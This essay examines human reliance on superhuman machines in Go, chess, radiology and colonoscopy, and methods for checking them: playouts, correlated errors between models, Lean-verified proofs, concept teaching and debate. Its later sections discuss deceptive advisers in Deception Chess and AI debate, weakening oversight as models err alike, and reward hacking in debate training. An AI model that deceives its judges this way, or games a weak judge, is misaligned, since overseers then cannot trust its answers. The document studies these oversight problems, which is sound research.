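Nearly all these experiments use machines that are about as good as people or moderately better, on questions whose answers the experimenter knows. The experimenter needs the answers to measure how often people were wrong to rely on the machine. But when a machine judges better than every expert, the correct answer is often unavailable, and that is when users most need to know whether to defer to the machine.

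Rare errors are also hard to study. A machine that is wrong once in 1,000 answers has a 95% chance of making no mistakes in a 50-question experiment. Researchers therefore use weaker machines or plant errors, as Skitka did in 12 of 100 events. Participants who see an error every few minutes may be more alert than someone whose program has been right for months, but they may also be less alert than a professional with a patient's life or a career at stake.

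The format of these experiments also differs from everyday use. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that the classic studies ask people to accept or override a single recommendation, while someone using a chatbot rephrases questions and combines parts of several answers. This makes it harder to tell which piece of advice the person relied on.

These limits make it risky to extend the findings to a program like AlphaGo or KataGo. If a machine is right 99.9% of the time, overriding it improves the results only if a person is more than 999 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. A general sense that something looks wrong is very unlikely to be that accurate. Knowledge of a specific fault can be accurate enough, as with KataGo's weakness with rings of stones, but players learned about that fault from games whose winner anyone could check.

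## What happened in professions that work with stronger machines

On 4 August 2016, less than five months after the Seoul match, Fan Hui explained game five, in which AlphaGo played white, to an audience at the US Go Congress. He was not very sure about many of the moves he proposed, but he joked that "AlphaGo thinks it's good for white, so I think so too", as Okun reported in *Fan Hui* (2016). The audience laughed, but Fan really was deferring to the program. He also had a reason to praise it, since he had spoken on DeepMind's behalf a week earlier at the European Go Congress, where he called AlphaGo a perfect teacher, according to American Go E-Journal (2016).

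Professional Go players, chess players and doctors have since worked with strong machines for years. Unlike short laboratory experiments, their records show what people do when a title or a patient's health is at stake. But a profession usually changes in several ways at once, so it is harder than in an experiment to tell what the machine caused.

### Better moves after 2016

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. For every position KataGo chose its own best move, and the human move lost marks for any shortfall in win rate:

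quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97%. By this measure, professional play improved comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee, and then improved sharply.

They also measured each game's novelty by how early a move produced a sequence that nobody in the database had played before. After 2016, players departed from earlier games sooner than the long-term trend predicted, and their new moves were better than new moves had been before. The table compares the average quality of moves with that of familiar moves before 2016, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game.

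| Type of move | Before strong AI | After strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 (baseline) | +0.60 points |
| The move that makes the game new | −0.61 points | +0.50 points |

A new move used to lower a player's win rate by about 0.6 percentage points, and now lowers it by about 0.1. A gain of 0.6 points on each ordinary move adds up to roughly 18 points over an opening, since each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

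The study's title gives novelty more credit than these figures support. Only one move in each game counts as new. If that move improves by 1.1 points and the other 59 improve by 0.6 each, it supplies about 3% of the total gain. Novelty could matter more than that if leaving known sequences early leads to positions that players handle better later. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

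There is better evidence that access to AI improved play. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite performance, summarises two investigations of Go. In the first, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of play stayed about level until a free program became available in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players. In the second, Go players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. Soldiers may also have had less time to study, so the lack of the program might not explain the whole difference.

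### Whether players understood or copied

A player can make better moves by memorising KataGo's choices without knowing why they work. Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained the improvement in human play after 2016. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's first choice, and when they removed those, the quality of the rest still rose. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games are already unlike any earlier game by move 21, and it rose in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. The rise in novelty hardly changed when they added 600,000 moves from AI games to the database, dated just before 2016 so that copied AI sequences would no longer count as new.

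These tests rule out the simplest kind of copying, in which players recite whole openings. They are weaker at ruling out copied corner sequences, which are more likely. Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner, and a player who has memorised KataGo's sequence can use it even when the rest of the board is new. A player may also have memorised KataGo's second choice, which appears on the same screen as its first.

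Other studies find signs of copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, over 300 years of games, human moves have increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, with a steep rise since 2017, when such a program became public. But agreement can also rise without copying, because two good players who think independently will agree more often as the weaker one improves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) concludes that people seem to improve by observing an AI's reasoning. This would help explain why the gains that Choi and colleagues measured began with the free program and not with the Seoul match, since a player with a program at home can try a different move and see how the program would answer it.

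The most recent study, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), measures how strongly the parts of a position depend on each other, a feature of play that is hard to memorise. Its measure is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of these dependencies. In games from 1980 to 2026, professionals sustained more tightly connected positions after AI arrived, close to those in games between the strongest programs. This suggests that they learned to manage complications, although a complicated position is not necessarily a well-played one. Tournaments between programs of mixed strength produced the highest values.

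Go players deferred to human experts before they had strong programs. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the 20th century, criticised a particular eighth move in an opening. The move had a respectable record and was growing in popularity, but it vanished from professional play shortly afterwards. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes this episode and analyses 118,348 games between humans since 1600. It finds that AI disturbed the choice of opening moves only modestly and briefly. Variety has declined recently, but AI may not be the cause, because many small groups of players merged into a few large ones over the same period. The analysis focuses on the first two moves, so it could miss larger changes later in the opening.

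None of this research can easily detect over-trust, because it usually judges moves by KataGo's own evaluation. A player who copies one of KataGo's mistakes gets a perfect score for that move. Professionals can check their own ordinary mistakes within seconds by asking a program, and they know the result of a game the same day. They discover KataGo's mistakes more slowly and less reliably, because two players who have studied with the same program may both miss the move that refutes its mistake, as happened for years with rings of stones.

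### Chess players who may use engines

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about a move, and the sport's international federation allows them to consult engines. The player chooses the opening, decides which lines the engine should search for longer, and makes the final choice when the engines' evaluations differ.

The hope that a chess player working with an engine would beat an engine alone comes largely from an online tournament in 2005, in which players could use any help they liked. Two American amateurs with ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov concluded that a weak player who worked well with machines could beat both a strong computer and a strong player who worked with machines badly. But this was one tournament, and the engines of 2005 had weaknesses that a careful person could notice and correct. Engines are now far stronger,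 so there are fewer such errors to find.

It is difficult to measure what the human still adds in correspondence chess, because draws have become much more common as engines have improved. The great majority of games in recent world championship finals were drawn. Suppose that 95% of games are drawn and that one player's judgement turns one draw in 50 into a win. This raises the player's average score by only about 0.01 points per game, while the standard deviation of a single game's score is about 0.11 points. It would take about 500 games to distinguish this advantage from luck, or more than 30 events at 16 games each.

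Games would also be drawn if both players were correcting their engines' errors, so the many draws do not prove that the humans contribute nothing. A direct test would match assisted players against the same engines running alone, with equal computers and equal time. Without such a test, a player who wins a correspondence title may have won through better judgement, a faster computer or more patience. Players also learn slowly from experience, because a game can last many months and a draw gives neither player much reason to doubt the engine.

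### Radiologists who put too little weight on the AI

Doctors have a further difficulty, since they often never learn the correct answer. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The experiment used an interface much like the one radiologists normally work with. Each radiologist saw the AI's predictions for some cases but not others, and likewise the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray.

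Agarwal and colleagues graded the answers against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who had both the X-ray and the patient's history. By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85, which is the chance that it rates a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. An ideal combination of the AI and a radiologist would have scored 0.88.

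On average, seeing the AI's prediction moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to it, but no closer to the specialists' opinion. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's prediction made the radiologists more accurate when it was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source:

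log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Here the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds of disease. Someone who correctly combines that evidence with their own estimate has b = d = 1, where b is the weight on the AI's evidence and d is the weight on their own estimate. The radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 30%, and the AI's evidence multiplies the odds by nine. The correct answer is 79%, but someone with the radiologists' weights would arrive at 46%.

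Giving the AI's predictions too little weight would, by itself, only have made the AI less helpful. The harm came from radiologists also treating its predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves, even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 40% chance of having it. On its own, this is strong evidence of disease. But a radiologist who has already noticed a suspicious shadow might expect the AI to report 70% if the shadow were real, so 40% is a reason for less concern. When the AI's predictions were between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although using the same information correctly would have lowered them.

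This poor weighing is a reason to replace the radiologists' verdicts with the AI's, but the clinical history gave the radiologists useful information that the AI lacked. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to give a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. Their recommendation depends on how the radiologists in the study used the AI. Better training might change that, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI.

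The main objection is that the study judged accuracy against specialists' opinions, so if the AI correctly saw something the specialists missed, the study counted it as an error. The results held up under several other standards, but most of these also relied on radiologists' opinions. Agarwal and colleagues explain that there is often no alternative. Doctors can confirm an enlarged heart, for example, only by imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy. A radiologist who wrongly overrules an AI about such a condition may therefore never find out.

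### How radiologists came to accept flagged clots

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows radiologists through years of ordinary work at eight sites of one US hospital system. It covers 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Between 2019 and 2022, the sites introduced an AI that flags suspected clots. Radiologists rejected 30% of its flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed only 2–3% of the time throughout.

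Radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot separate these explanations, and they add a third, that hospitals and fear of lawsuits may encourage radiologists to agree with the flags. The decisive number, the share of flags that were false alarms, is missing. If it was 30%, radiologists rejected about the right number at first and too few later, but if it was 12%, they rejected too many at first.

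Published averages for similar tools do not supply this number. On average, those tools detect 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of scans without one. If 10% of patients have a clot, an average tool would flag about 21% of scans. The hospital's AI flagged only 10.7%, so it must have raised far fewer false alarms.

Radiologists also differed widely. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% of flags to rejecting none. Among the most sceptical 5%, the rejection rate fell from at least 65% to 30% by the second year, but rose back to about 50% by the fifth. Steadily growing carelessness would not easily explain this rebound. It could be partly chance, since many radiologists saw only a few flags a year.

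Follow-up scans give radiologists very little feedback. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. With the AI in place, an average radiologist read 10.4 of these scans a month, so the AI flagged about one scan a month and the radiologist rejected about one flag every six months. If 3.8% of those patients came back, the radiologist would see a rejected flag followed up about once in 12 years. Follow-up scans therefore can't have taught individual radiologists to trust the AI within two years. The radiologists must have relied on something else, such as a second look at the spot the AI had marked, news of patients from other doctors, or colleagues' opinions.

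The follow-up scans are also hard to interpret. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, both they and the AI found no clot in 54% of the later scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot. Death rates hardly changed after the AI was introduced, but radiologists and the AI disagreed about only 3.3% of scans, so even serious mistakes among those would barely affect the death rate among all patients.

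### Colonoscopy on days without the AI

A doctor who relies on a machine may also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The centres switched it on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

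Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

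Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. This would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, and a lapse is easier to believe after three months in doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience. But the patients changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. On days with the AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original rate. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without the AI would both have fallen.

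*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises similar objections and finds no other study with direct evidence of lost skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, according to Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It counted the patients in whom the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

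| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using the AI was statistically clear. Adjusted for differences between patients, their rate after the AI was removed was almost the same as at the start. This comparison is uncertain because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and all seven had gained experience in the meantime. Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that study a reassuring signal, but three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

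The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, and so had no dependence to overcome. It didn't help them find more polyps, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

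If the Polish result is sound, it also changes how to read the trials that show a benefit from AI. These trials compare examinations with and without AI, often by the same doctors in the same months. They would show a benefit if the AI made doctors better when it was on, but also if it made them worse when it was off. To tell these effects apart, researchers would have to compare the results with those of doctors who have never used the AI, or with the same doctors' results from before they used it. The second comparison again has the problem that the patients may have changed.

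Doctors are unlikely to notice such a change in themselves. Nobody tells a doctor about an adenoma he has just missed, and it may take years to become a cancer, if it ever does. He could watch his own detection rate, but he would need about 820 examinations before the change and 820 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged about 14 of these examinations a month before the AI arrived, so each half of the comparison would take nearly five years. Learning whether the AI saves lives takes even longer. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of the field, notes it is unclear whether finding more very small polyps reduces deaths, because long-term studies are lacking.

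## Ways to check a judgement one could not have made

Doctors who may never learn whether a machine's advice was right would benefit from a way to check it when they receive it. People may be able to check a verdict they could not have reached, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Most people can confirm that a completed sudoku is correct, even if they could not have solved it. A verdict about a Go position or an X-ray has no such simple check, so people have to devise one.

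### Playing the position out

At move 90 of the last Seoul game, AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 84%, while Ormerod and An Younggil thought the game was level. DeepMind's engineers could have tested this estimate without knowing much about Go, by having two copies of the program play on from that position many times and counting how often AlphaGo's side won.

Suppose someone wants to test whether AlphaGo's side has an 85% chance of winning or a 50% chance. They play 18 games and accept the higher figure if AlphaGo's side wins at least 13. If the true chance is 50%, they will wrongly accept 85% only 4.8% of the time. If the true chance is 85%, they will wrongly reject it 4.2% of the time. At one second per move, each game would take about three minutes, though AlphaGo plays worse at that speed.

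Smaller differences take many more games. To tell a chance p from a lower chance q, with a 5% risk of each mistake, the number of games is roughly

n = (1.645 × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(q(1 − q))) / (p − q))²

It takes about 265 games to tell a 60% win rate from a 50% one, and about 620 to tell 85% from 80%. The games must also differ from one another, so the engineers would have to add some randomness to the choice of moves.

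DeepMind used a similar check to set AlphaGo Zero's resignation threshold, by playing out some games that the program would have resigned.

The method fails when both players have the same blind spot. Suppose KataGo estimates its chances at 99% in a position where a knowledgeable opponent could capture a ring of its stones. If neither copy finds the capture, KataGo's side will win about 99% of the games, whether they play 18 or 18,000. Extra games reduce the effect of luck but don't correct an error both players share. If the opposing copy found the capture in one game in 100, the total would fall only to about 98%. The engineers would learn more from studying how KataGo lost those games than from counting them.

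A better test would be for a professional who thinks Lee is ahead to take Lee's side and play on against AlphaGo. If the professional won several such games, AlphaGo's estimate would be in serious doubt, because the professional is the weaker player. Losing them would prove little, since AlphaGo might have outplayed the professional from a worse position.

### Asking a second program

The engineers could also use another program to judge who is winning. Its agreement is stronger evidence if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two programs each answer 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 99.7% of the time. But if the second program is wrong on 60% of the questions that the first gets wrong, they are both right on 93% of questions and both wrong on 3%. An answer they agree on is then right 96.9% of the time, only about two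 percentage points better than one program alone.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured this overlap by testing 15 language models on legal questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The vote may have scored lower partly because weaker models outvoted the best one, but the 87% is hard to explain unless the models share misconceptions.

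For numerical estimates, a formula gives the value of extra opinions. If the errors of N estimates have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as good as the average of this many independent estimates:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors when roughly estimating quantities. At that correlation, thirty estimates from different models would be worth about 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 1.7 (1 / 0.591).

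Choosing programs from different companies helps little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models and found that when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company raised this rate by only about two percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warned that a second model may become a less useful check just as people find it harder to spot a model's mistakes.

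These results are about language models, and the overlap between Go programs could be larger or smaller. But KataGo and Leela Zero come from separate projects, and Pelrine beat both with the ring attack, so if they agree that a ring of stones is safe, their agreement is very weak evidence that it is.

Disagreement is more informative. In the example with 60% overlap, the two programs disagree on 4% of the questions, and the first program is wrong on half of those. A disagreement therefore raises the chance that the first program is wrong from 5% to 50%. But 60% of its errors produce no disagreement.

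A weaker judge with different weaknesses could catch more of the program's errors. Suppose the program answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a person who is right 80% of the time makes errors independently of it. The person would object to 40 of the program's 50 wrong answers, but also to 190 of its 950 right ones. These objections are of little use without a reliable way to settle the 230 disputed answers.

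### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much better way to settle disputes. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that reads a theorem and its proof in a formal language and accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The check works even if the person or machine that found the proof is careless, dishonest or impossible to understand.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, together with a version in Lean. The theorem compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If a two-by-two table has a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables the determinant also has some minus signs that the permanent lacks. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, and the new proofs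 establish that there is none for the permanent.

As the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n-by-n table is at least

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c, once n is large enough. Any fixed power of n can be written as n^k = exp(k × log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k × log n for every k, the number of steps grows faster than any power of n. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

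Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, with 73,000 lines of Lean, while OpenAI's proof has 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). A proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models a few days earlier, runs to 17.4 million lines, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A person reading one line per second, eight hours a day, would need more than a year and a half to finish it, but Lean can check every line.

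*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP share some ideas and differ at key steps. Mathematicians with a proof in Lean don't need to know how often the two systems make the same mistakes, as they would if they had only the systems' claims that the conjecture was true.

People must still check that the formal theorem matches what they meant. As 新智元 points out, Lean cannot detect a missing assumption or a changed definition. Suppose the formal definition of a calculation accidentally allowed addition but not multiplication. Lean would then accept a proof of the theorem, but the theorem would be trivially true because no sum of the entries always equals ad + bc.

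Lean protects against mistakes that make the formal statement false. For example, the theorem excludes number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, because plus and minus are the same there, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. If someone forgot this exclusion, the formal statement would be false and Lean would reject any proof of it. The dangerous mistakes are therefore those that make the statement too easy to prove.

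A person looking for such mistakes can concentrate on the statement and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof. They can also test the definitions on a known result. For example, it should be possible to prove under the same definitions that the determinant can be calculated quickly. With the faulty definition that allows only addition, no such proof would be possible, which would expose the mistake.

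Mathematicians disagree about how much doubt a Lean check leaves. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop*, expects humans to need time to read and understand AI-written proofs, and mentions critics who argue that a Lean version does not correspond to the proof in ordinary language. Aaronson thinks Lean certifies the VP ≠ VNP proofs to a much higher standard than journals normally require, and dismisses objections about small deviations. If the Lean version proves the paper's theorem by a different route, the theorem still holds, but if it proves a different theorem, Lean has not verified the paper's result.

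A proof also settles only the statement it proves. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have answers that are quick to check but not to find. The new proofs raised Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP only from 95% to 96%.

Most expert judgements have no proof that anyone could write down. To prove that AlphaGo is winning, one would need an answer to every reply its opponent could make. Even if the opponent had only ten replies worth considering on each of the next 20 turns, the proof would have to cover 10²⁰ lines of play. A diagnosis from an X-ray can't be proved either, because no set of formal rules leads from the image to the diagnosis.

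### Teaching experts what the machine has learned

Another approach is to try to teach experts the idea behind a machine's move, so that they can assess similar moves for themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this in chess, where AlphaZero had learned to play far better than any human without studying human games (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

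They looked for concepts in the numbers that AlphaZero's network produces as it processes a position. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line that it rejected. Let z⁺ be the network's numbers at some point in the preferred line and z⁻ its numbers at the same point in the rejected one. A concept is a list of weights, v, for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

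at every step, where the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. Many lists satisfy this, so they chose one with small weights, most of them zero. The idea is that v picks out something that AlphaZero's plan increases and the worse plan does not.

Many of the concepts were useless or already familiar to people. To find those that could be taught, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept, then tested it on new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest, which could be described at least as well using patterns from human games.

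Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took the final test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
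| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant. A cruder test that counts only the rises and falls gives weaker evidence, since a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen by chance about 11% of the time. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although players at this level already look for such moves.

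The scoring is a bigger limitation for someone deciding whether to trust AlphaZero. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so a grandmaster who learned one of AlphaZero's mistakes would have scored well. The same problem applies to the Go moves that researchers graded using KataGo.

An expert who understands a plan can test it. In one puzzle, a grandmaster placed a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a black knight, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen. Because the pawn has moved, Black's king is exposed and White stands better, but without that pawn move White would be lost. A grandmaster can check this by setting up the position with and without the pawn move. With only AlphaZero's win rate, the grandmaster would not have known which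 positions to compare.

This is a slow way to check a machine. It took a research team, a method for searching the network and some of the best players in the world. Even after seeing the solution, the players called one idea "hard to spot". DeepMind's engineers in Seoul could not have become strong enough at Go to follow such lessons.

### Advisers who argue with each other

A person who can't learn enough to judge a question might still be able to judge an argument about it. If one adviser gives a wrong answer, another has a reason to point out the mistake, and recognizing a mistake once it has been pointed out may be easier than finding it.

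*Deception Chess*, a series of games on LessWrong, tested this with human advisers. In the first game, three stronger players advised a player called Alex against a computer. One adviser was honest and two wanted him to lose, but he did not know which was which. They discussed the moves in a group chat for about two and a half hours.

Alex won, but he put a 70% probability on one of the liars being the honest adviser. He had mostly judged the moves instead of the advisers, and he found it much easier to recognise a good suggestion than to think of one. The result is only mildly encouraging, because the computer played badly. The liar Alex trusted had been giving mostly good advice to win his confidence, and the game ended before the liar could exploit it.

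In one exchange, the honest adviser mistakenly recommended an aggressive queen move. A liar also thought it was the best move, so he invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex chose a safer move. A chess engine later showed that the queen could have been trapped, so the lie saved Alex from a mistake that might have lost the game.

In the second game, a newcomer to chess had much stronger advisers and lost. The honest adviser called a tempting capture a horrible blunder, but the player was short of time and made it anyway. He was also confused about chess notation, so the wider gap in skill was not the only reason for the loss.

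Readers had similar trouble in *AI debate*, a related exercise in which a chess player wrote the arguments for two imaginary AIs, one honest and one deceptive. In the first position, all three readers who chose between the recommended moves picked the weaker one, though the difference between the moves was small. One of them agreed with the honest AI at first, but became suspicious because he could not follow its long line of moves.

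In the second position he could question both AIs. He ended up 75% confident in the deceptive one, whose move was a serious blunder. He had asked about other replies to that move, but not the one that refuted it. Even after six moves of the engine's analysis he could not see why his side was losing.

Experiments with larger numbers of judges are more favourable to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a strong language model argued for opposite answers to questions about unfamiliar science and technology. A non-expert judge chose an answer before and after reading three short contributions from each copy. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) made a similar comparison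 using claims about COVID-19.

| Human judges in | Type of advice | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Two advisers debating | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Two advisers debating | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

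Debate helped in both experiments. In the first, however, the judges began below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the experimenters made sure about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. After the debate they were not far above 50%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

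The comparison is also little help in deciding whether to follow a machine with a good record, since an adviser who is wrong half the time deserves no trust. Someone who always follows a machine that is right 95% of the time would do much worse by switching to debates that leave people right 70% of the time. Debate is more promising when a machine's record is unknown or its answers may be dishonest.

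Weaker AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Using groups of judges did not reliably help either. When similar AI judges discussed a question, those in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

More rounds of argument may help a weak judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training a language model through debate, with another model as judge. When the researchers weakened the judge, the second debater, a critic, easily swayed it. When they also let the first debater reply to the critic, the trained model was almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply.

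The chess exercises suggest a more specific remedy, which is to end the argument with something the judge can check. A full proof that one side is winning in Go might have to cover 10²⁰ lines of play, but two equally strong advisers who disagree can play out a single line, each choosing the moves they think best. The judge then only has to count the score on the final board. An adviser who knows about KataGo's weakness could win such a dispute by capturing the ring. If neither adviser knows about it, they will agree that the ring is safe, and the judge will have no dispute to settle.
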